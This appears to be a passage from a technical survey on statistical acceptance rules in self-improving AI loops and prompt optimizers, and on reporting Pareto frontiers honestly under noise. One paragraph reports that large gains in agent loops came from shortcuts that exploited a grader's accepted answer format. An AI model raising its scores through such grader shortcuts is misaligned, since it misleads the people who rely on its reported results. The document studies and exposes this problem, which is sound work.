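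The 5% limit applies to each decision separately. Over 20 independent decisions between equally good versions, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 64%. *PACE* also tried correcting for the number of rounds, but this made the test so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement entirely.

Small tests make this trade-off severe. *ScienceClaw* (2026) analyses a loop with only two test episodes and a guard that accepts a change only if both episodes improve. If a useless change makes each episode look better 20% of the time and worse 20% of the time, a greedy rule accepts it 28% of the time and the guard 4%. If a useful change improves each episode 50% of the time and harms it 10% of the time, the greedy rule accepts it 65% of the time and the guard 25%.

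### Whole runs on a reused test

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before testing the rules. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, produced four rewrites of their own instructions per round for 20 rounds. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting customer messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each loop used the same selection items in every round, and Hu and Tang measured its real progress on 600 held-out items.

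After 20 greedy rounds, the final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, scores on the selection items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The next table gives the average change in held-out accuracy, in points, over eight seeds with 16 selection items.

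| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance overall. The Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. The McNemar test accepted very few changes. This did no harm on Banking77 but lost most of the possible gain on TREC. An anytime-valid test, which Hu and Tang tried only in exploratory runs, accepted no changes with 16 items.

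On TREC, using more selection items helped more than using a stricter rule. With 256 items, the greedy gain rose to 24.2 points for the smaller model and 20.4 for the larger one, though each round took 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K, more items made no clear difference.

#### Why stricter rules did not help

The rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy.

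Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs. In the second half of the greedy runs with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by about 13.6 points. A later candidate had to beat this inflated score unless it happened to benefit from the same items. Greedy acceptance therefore became stricter without any formal test.

It is less clear how many real improvements lock-in prevented. In runs with 256 selection items, the share of candidates that scored higher than the incumbent on those items fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% after the tenth. The share that scored higher on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of that 16% led by less than 1.8 points, which is about the error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real improvements.

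Drawing new selection items in every round removes the inflated score. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with three seeds. The loop accepted twice as many changes, but its real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, an incumbent score inflated by luck also protects the loop from bad changes.

#### Overstated gains in prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them with Bayesian optimization. The table compares, in points, the gain in validation score with the real gain on held-out items.

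| Optimizer and task | 16 items: validation gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: validation gain | 256 items: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures describe the scores that the optimizers use for selection. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets.

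A larger validation set made GEPA's own estimate far more accurate but did not improve its results. Each version had 2,250 evaluations, so the one with 16 validation items could build a pool of 91 programs, compared with 9 for the one with 256. MIPROv2 chose among nearly the same instructions with either set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

When GEPA started from an already strong program, almost all of its apparent progress came from the winner's curse. With 16 validation items, its score on them rose 25 points on both tasks, while held-out accuracy rose 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

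#### Agents with noisier tasks

Coding agents' scores also vary between attempts at the same task. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied loops that change an agent's prompts, written skills, memories or surrounding code without changing its weights. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the scores recorded by the loops rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers rescored the same versions with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

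They also tested selection on a fixed pool of 100 skills. Choosing by one attempt per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip. About 62% of the skills this rule accepted were worse than the baseline, although the uncertainty is too wide to show that the rule did worse than accepting at random. In a separate pool, picking the best of 100 skills for each task gained about 3 points more than luck would explain, so useful changes existed, but one attempt per task was too noisy to identify them.

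A stricter statistical test would not catch every false improvement. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains and found that many came from shortcuts, such as using the one answer format that a grader accepted. A shortcut like this raises the measured score, so it can pass any significance test on that score. After they repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

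### The AutoScientists rule for training runs

The AutoScientists system by Gao and colleagues is a team of AI agents that run experiments and share one incumbent, called the champion. In one task, each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its loss. The acceptance rule uses σ, the standard deviation between seeds:

- If the candidate beats the champion by more than 2σ, accept it.
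- If it wins by 2σ or less, train it again with a second seed and accept it only if both runs beat the champion.
- If it does not win, reject it.

A threshold of two standard deviations suggests a false acceptance rate of about 2%, but that would require an exact score for the champion. If both scores come from single runs, the gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. An equally good candidate then passes the first threshold with probability

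1 − Φ(2σ / (σ√2)) = 1 − Φ(1.41) ≈ 7.9%

This assumes normally distributed noise and that neither score was selected for being high.

Another 42% of equal candidates win by less than 2σ and get a second run. In total, the rule accepts about 34% of equal candidates, compared with 50% for a greedy rule. The second run is a weak check because the system compares it with the same champion score. If that score was low by chance, both runs will probably beat it. Even if the champion's score were exactly right, the rule would accept 26% of equal candidates.

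After the first acceptance, however, the champion's score is probably too good, because the rule selected the champion using that score. The next table shows how much this changes what the rule accepts.

| Champion's score | Equal candidate accepted | Candidate truly better by σ accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 26% | 73% |
| Too good by σ | 2.6% | 26% |

A champion with a lucky score therefore blocks nearly three quarters of candidates that are better by σ. Retraining the champion with new seeds would correct its score. If that score were the average of four new runs, an equally good candidate would pass the first threshold 3.7% of the time.

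The rule also depends on a good estimate of σ. The system calculates this estimate from the pairs of runs that the second check produces, starting with three pairs and fixing the value after five. Even if those pairs were a random sample, the true σ could be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. If the estimate is half the true value, an equal candidate passes the first threshold 24% of the time.

In one case, Gao and colleagues started from an already tuned champion. Over 93 experiments, the agents accepted seven changes, which reduced the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. σ was about 0.0007 in repeat runs, so the average improvement was only about one σ, and most of the changes probably needed the second run. The total improvement of almost 7σ is hard to explain by luck, since the best of 100 equally good configurations would beat the average by about 2.5σ. Some of the seven changes may still have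 contributed nothing. The main ablation experiments removed other parts of the system but kept the acceptance rule, so they do not show whether the rule helped.

A loop with two noisy objectives can require a gain of 2σ on both. With independent noise and single unselected runs, a candidate equal to the incumbent would pass 0.6% of the time, but one that is truly better by σ on both objectives would pass only 6% of the time. This rule would also reject useful trade-offs between the objectives, so a developer who wants a frontier needs to keep several incumbents.

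### Evidence from loops that refit or retrain models

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct test of acceptance rules on newly fitted models. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier that predicts forest cover. The loop fitted each candidate on 50,000 examples and compared it with the current classifier on a reused evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Another 50,000 held-out examples showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

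They attribute false acceptances to three causes: choosing the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and adapting proposals to earlier results on the same items. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests deal with the first two. To handle the third, their method, REUSE, tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any, and never the scores. New proposals can then depend on the evaluation items only through the list of past decisions. REUSE counts every possible list and divides the allowed error among them. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, each of *K* candidates gets an error budget of

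δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

where α is the error allowed for the whole run, C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances in the earlier rounds, and the weights wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divide the budget over rounds and acceptances.

With α = 5% and eight candidates, δ is 0.16% in the first round. By round 100, after five acceptances, it is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. The gain needed for acceptance grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. If the two versions differ on 10% of 10,000 items, the required gain rises from about 1.2 points to 3.1. A loop with 16 items could not meet values of δ this small after the first few rounds.

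REUSE made no false acceptances over 30 seeds at each evaluation-set size, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by competing methods were false. As in Hu and Tang's study, avoiding false acceptances did not produce a better final system, but here REUSE's final accuracy was still within 0.04 points of the best competitors'. Sun and colleagues test the fitted classifiers, so their guarantee does not cover how a recipe's score would change with a new training seed.

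Other retraining loops show how developers handle training noise in practice, but give less evidence about which rule works best. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that improves an industrial recommendation system. It accepts a candidate only if its loss is at least 0.0005 lower than that of a "variance probe" from the same round. Comparing within a round should reduce the risk of lock-in, because the loop does not keep comparing candidates with one old score.

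*ReVision3D* (2026) searches for ways to train a model that reads 3D medical scans. Two repeat runs suggested a noise floor of 0.050 on the model's performance measure. After 100 training steps, three of ten new recipes appeared to pass the acceptance threshold. The loop then trained the two strongest for 400 steps, but their gains were 0.046 and 0.017, and it accepted neither. The longer runs also guarded against accepting recipes that only learn faster early in training.

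In *Build, Don't Play*, Ma and Wang (2026) used AI agents to develop a model that plays the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Their system releases a new version only after testing it on seeds not used to select it, and this check held back some candidates. The agents made the check a permanent rule after tracing an earlier error to their own method.

A loop can also make quick decisions during the search and save the stricter test for the end. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures the noise between seeds, then judges each change by a single run. At the end, it retrains the best configuration with new seeds and reports the average result. It counts the improvement as real only if the improvement in that average exceeds the noise by a set margin and the configuration meets the task's constraints on every seed. It then resets each changed setting to its default,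 one at a time, to find out which of the accepted changes mattered.

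## Checking and reporting the final frontier

When a search ends, the finalists' scores are too favourable on average, and some of the finalists may truly be dominated. A final check takes three steps:

1. Freeze the list. Before looking at any new data, the developer writes down the finalists, the objectives, the reference point for the hypervolume and any margins for "at least as good".
2. Measure every finalist again on items that played no part in the search, after retraining with new seeds if the claim is about recipes.
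3. Report every finalist with both sets of scores, including those that turn out to be dominated.

Suppose a search ends with five models on its validation frontier. The developer knows each model's cost exactly and scores all five on the same 1,000 new items.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 requests | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cents | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| B | 15 cents | 7.0% | 7.9% |
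| C | 20 cents | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| D | 30 cents | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| E | 40 cents | 4.0% | 4.6% |

All five models did worse on the test than in validation, by 0.7 points on average, as the winner's curse predicts. C dominates D on the test data, although neither dominated the other in validation.

### Why dropping the losers is another selection

Recomputing the frontier on the test data, dropping D and publishing the other four would bias the reported test scores, because those scores would also decide which models appear in the report. Suppose C and D truly have the same error rate, and the noise specific to each model has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The lower of their two test scores will then be 0.34 points too low on average. Horn and colleagues evaluated their searches by recomputing the frontier on the test data in 2017, and Karl and colleagues also suggest determining the frontier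 on the test set.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in this practice. First, it overstates what users get, because a user who chose D for its validation score gets D's test performance even if the report leaves D out. Second, a search method can exploit it by returning as many models as possible and letting their test scores determine which ones are reported. If a method returned 20 models with the same cost and a true error rate of 6%, the lowest test error would be about 4.6%, assuming independent noise.

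A developer may still decide not to ship D after seeing the test results, but the remaining models then need a third measurement.

### Bounds on test performance

A search with a single objective returns one model, and its test score is the result. A search with several objectives returns a set of models, some of which may dominate others on the test data, so it is unclear which ones the hypervolume should count. Feurer and colleagues propose computing the hypervolume twice, once for an optimistic frontier and once for a pessimistic one. The optimistic frontier contains the returned models that no other returned model dominates on the test data. The pessimistic frontier contains those that dominate no other returned model on the same data. The difference between the two hypervolumes is called the approximation gap.

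In the example, the optimistic frontier is A, B, C and E, and the pessimistic frontier is A, B, D and E. With the reference point at 10% error and 50 cents, as in the opening section, the hypervolumes are:

| Frontier | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Validation scores, all five models | 173 |
| Test scores, optimistic | 148.5 |
| Test scores, pessimistic | 127.5 |

The gap of 21 comes from costs between 20 and 40 cents. Between 20 and 30 cents, the optimistic frontier has C's 6.2% error and the pessimistic frontier has B's 7.9%, which contributes 10 × 1.7 = 17. Between 30 and 40 cents, the optimistic frontier still has C's 6.2% and the pessimistic frontier has D's 6.6%, which adds 10 × 0.4 = 4.

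Feurer and colleagues call one search better than another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. A stricter criterion requires the first's whole pessimistic frontier to dominate the second's optimistic frontier. They tried both criteria on a credit dataset with 1,000 customers, using random search to tune a random forest and a linear model for precision and recall.

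| Configurations tried | Random forest, pessimistic to optimistic | Linear model, pessimistic to optimistic | Better by hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.597 to 0.599 | Linear model |
| 200 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.586 to 0.599 | Random forest |
| 500 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.564 to 0.592 | Undecided |

The validation hypervolume rose throughout for both models, but the pessimistic hypervolume fell for both between 200 and 500 configurations. The stricter criterion did not separate the two models even at 200 configurations, because some of the linear model's solutions remained undominated.

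These ranges are not confidence intervals. The test set had only 200 customers, about 60 of them in the positive class, so one positive customer could change recall by more than 1.5 percentage points. The linear model's range of 0.002 at 50 configurations is far too narrow to include that noise. Feurer and colleagues leave measurement noise, repeated runs and cross-validation to future work.

The gap can also be zero when users are badly misled. Suppose one model has a 4% false-positive rate and a 7% false-negative rate on validation data, another has the reverse, and the two models' rates swap on test data. Neither model dominates the other on either dataset, so the gap is zero. But a user who picked the first model for its low false-positive rate gets 7% instead of 4%.

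More data makes such errors smaller. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves a relation between the frontier on a finite sample and the true frontier, which justifies using the sample frontier to find approximations to all truly optimal models. But the proof's procedure for matching the two frontiers requires the true scores, which developers don't have, so they can't use it to decide which measured models to trust.

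### Nested resampling

With little data, a single test set is too small to be informative. Nested resampling repeats the whole search on different parts of the data:

1. Divide the data into, for example, ten outer parts, and set one aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other nine parts. The search compares candidates by cross-validation within those nine parts and returns a frontier.
3. Train the returned configurations on all nine parts, score them on the part set aside, and compute the hypervolume of those scores.
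4. Repeat with each of the other outer parts and average the ten hypervolumes.

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Tuning and Feature Selection using Filter Ensembles* (Binder, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure to compare searches for accurate models that need few input features. Only configurations on the frontier from step 2 counted toward the test hypervolume, so the searches could not use the test data to recover a configuration they had rejected. The hypervolume ignores returned configurations that became dominated on the test data, so it is the optimistic figure. A developer can also compute the pessimistic figure in each outer part. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Each search allowed up to 2,000 configurations with ten-fold cross-validation, or up to 200,000 training runs over the ten outer parts.

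The outer loop has to include every step that uses the labels. Cong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Evaluation of Sparse Multi-Objective Evolutionary Gene-Panel Discovery for Diabetic Nephropathy*, searched for small sets of genes that identify a kidney disease, using tissue from 61 people. In each of 20 outer splits, they repeated the initial gene screening, the search and the choice of one gene set from the frontier. The sets NSGA-II chose had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) of 100% inside the search but 89.4% on the people set aside. When Cong and colleagues shuffled the disease labels, the procedure did no better than chance, which suggests it leaked no information.

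Nested resampling evaluates the search procedure, so it does not show that any particular frontier is right. In this study, the gene sets that each of the six search algorithms chose in different splits had an average overlap of at most 5%, measured as shared genes divided by all genes in either set. A simpler method that keeps genes selected repeatedly in random half-samples reached 87%. To get the final product, the developer runs the search once more on all the data and reports the nested result as an estimate of how well that procedure works.

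Because the outer splits share training data, Cong and colleagues used Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which multiplies the variance between splits by 1/*k* + n_test/n_train instead of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of splits. With 20 splits and a fifth of the data set aside each time, the factor is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 instead of 0.05, which makes the standard error about 2.4 times as large.

### Judging a search method under noise

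Researchers who compare search methods have to decide which scores to use when computing the hypervolume. Using the scores observed during the search favors methods whose models got lucky evaluations. On artificial problems, researchers often use the true scores of the returned models, but this leaves out what Branke calls error by selection, which arises because users choose among those models by their measured scores.

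The five-model example shows the difference if we treat test scores as true. Suppose each user has a maximum cost and picks the affordable model with the lowest validation error. Adding up the advantage over the reference point for all maximum costs from 10 to 50 cents gives a hypervolume for each way of scoring:

| Basis | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Validation scores | 173 |
| True scores, if every user chose the best model | 148.5 |
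| True scores of the models users would choose | 144.5 |

The last two figures differ by 4 because users with 30 to 40 cents to spend pick D, although C is cheaper and better.

Branke applies this idea to the R2 measure, which averages the result over users with different preferences. Let *U* be a cost that a user with preference λᵢ wants to minimize, *r* the reported scores and *t* the true ones. The new measure, averaged over *m* users, is

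nR2 = (1/m) Σᵢ U(t_{j(i)}, λᵢ), where j(i) is the model with the lowest U(r_j, λᵢ)

For example, suppose a user considers one percentage point of error as bad as spending 11 cents. The user picks E, expecting a total of 40 + 11 × 4.0 = 84 cents. E's true total is 90.6 cents, so C would have been the better choice at 88.2 cents.

Branke tested the measure on one fixed set of solutions, adding increasing amounts of noise to their reported scores. Lower values are better. As the noise grew, the ordinary R2 of the reported scores improved from 12.7 to 7.1, while the new measure worsened from 13.0 to 13.4. A measure based only on true scores would not have changed, so such a measure does not reflect how accurately a method estimates scores.

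Branke left a hypervolume version to future work. Cattelani and Fortino evaluated DOSA-MO with a similar measure, the cross hypervolume, which scores models on new data after users have chosen them by their training scores. They also report the difference between the cross hypervolume and the hypervolume estimated during the search. In the example, this difference is 173 − 144.5 = 28.5.

A few bad models can have a large effect on a measure such as the cross hypervolume. In *Genetic algorithms for multi-omic feature selection*, Cattelani and Fortino (2026) predicted the survival of kidney cancer patients. Adding gene data to clinical variables substantially raised the scores during the search but did not improve accuracy on new patients. The cross hypervolume was still higher with gene data, because the search on clinical variables had chosen some models with overestimated scores, including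 one that did worse than chance on new patients. Their plots of expected against measured scores show this overestimation.

Even a correctly computed hypervolume may not reflect what matters to the user. In *LEAF*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared four evolutionary searches for small sets of symptoms that distinguish respiratory syndromes in traditional Chinese medicine. Hypervolume differed significantly among the searches and was highest for NSGA-II, which had the lowest classification score on the test data. The test scores did not differ significantly, so NSGA-II was not necessarily worse, but its higher hypervolume brought no visible benefit.

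#### Measured or predicted candidates

A search with a surrogate can return either configurations it has already trained or untried ones that the surrogate predicts will do well. This choice also affects the search. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* notes that ordinary expected hypervolume improvement is optimal for choosing the last run only if scores are exact and the final frontier comes from observed configurations.

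A configuration needs at least one training run before it can go on a final frontier. If the developer selected trained configurations by their predicted scores, the report should also include their measured scores.

Branke suggests that leaving very uncertain candidates off the list can help users. Suppose a surrogate predicts a 5% error for an untried model F at 25 cents. Users with 25 to 40 cents to spend would pick F over C and D, and would gain on average if its true error were below about 6.5%. So uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave F out. But if F had the best of many uncertain predictions, its true error is likely to be higher than predicted, because of the winner's curse.

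### Showing the uncertainty

Error bars on each score help, but they do not show how certain the frontier is. If five models have independent 95% intervals, all five intervals contain their true values only 77% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires intervals that extend 2.58 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. With two noisy objectives, each model needs a region in the plane. If the noise is normal and independent between objectives, a 95% region for one model is an ellipse that extends 2.45 standard errors along each axis, and correlated noise tilts the ellipse.

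The same issue affects bands drawn around a whole frontier. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which studies when to stop a language model's reasoning, resamples the questions and then the model's attempts at each one. It recomputes the frontier in every resample and takes the middle 95% of results at each budget as its band. The paper describes this band as pointwise, meaning that it has 95% confidence at any one budget but less for the entire curve. Recomputing the frontier also selects the luckiest scores in each resample, so the resampled frontiers look slightly better on average than the original.

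A count of the resamples in which each model stays on the frontier is often easier to understand. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) did this for methods that shorten a model's reasoning, with 10,000 resamples per benchmark and the same test items for every method in each resample. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the two methods on the original frontier stayed there in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamples. The exact frontier recurred less often because nearby methods sometimes joined it.

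These shares depend on what the developer resamples. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled whole benchmarks instead of test items. One model ranked first in 52% of resamples and its closest rival in 42%. Removing one benchmark, BoolQ, changed the shares to 27% and 67%.

A list of unresolved pairs shows where more measurements would help. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ranked 16 language models on coding problems and found that only 3 of the 15 adjacent pairs were clearly separated at the 95% level. It did not correct for testing 15 pairs, but a correction could not have increased the number of separated pairs.

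### A report for five models

The next table reports the five models from the start of this section. The intervals for test error have joint 95% confidence. The shares assume normally distributed noise, with a standard error of 0.85 points for the difference between any two models, which is realistic for two models that disagree on about 72 of the 1,000 items. A pair counts as unresolved if neither model has the lower error in at least 95% of resamples, with no correction for comparing ten pairs.

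| Model | Cost | Validation error | Test error | Joint interval | On the frontier | Unresolved against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cents | 8.0% | 8.4% | 6.1 to 10.7% | 100% | B |
| B | 15 cents | 7.0% | 7.9% | 5.7 to 10.1% | 72% | A, D |
| C | 20 cents | 6.0% | 6.2% | 4.2 to 8.2% | 97% | D |
| D | 30 cents | 5.2% | 6.6% | 4.6 to 8.6% | 31% | B, C |
| E | 40 cents | 4.0% | 4.6% | 2.9 to 6.3% | 96% | None |

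The developer should also report how many configurations the search tried, how many runs and test items are behind each score, and whether the claim is about the trained weights or the training recipes. Each model here comes from one training run, so the table supports claims only about these weights.

A is always on the frontier because it is the cheapest. C and E are fairly safe choices. B probably makes fewer errors than A, but the evidence is too weak to establish that B is worth the extra 5 cents. There is little reason to pay for D, although the data do not prove that C dominates it. The frontier is A, B, C and E in about 47% of resamples and contains all five models in about 21%. Some pairs are resolved even though their intervals overlap, because the models share test items.

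When reading someone else's frontier, several signs should reduce your confidence in it:

- The report gives only the scores that the search used for selection.
- The search returned dozens of models, but none is dominated on the test data. The report may have left out the losers.
- The report does not say how many configurations the search tried.
- Neighbours on the frontier differ by less than about 2.8σ, and each has only one run.
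- The report recommends recipes, but its error bars come from resampling test items.
- Scores inside the search are perfect or nearly so, as in the gene study.
- The frontier changes substantially when the developer removes one benchmark or uses a different data split.
- The report presents surrogate predictions as if they were measurements.
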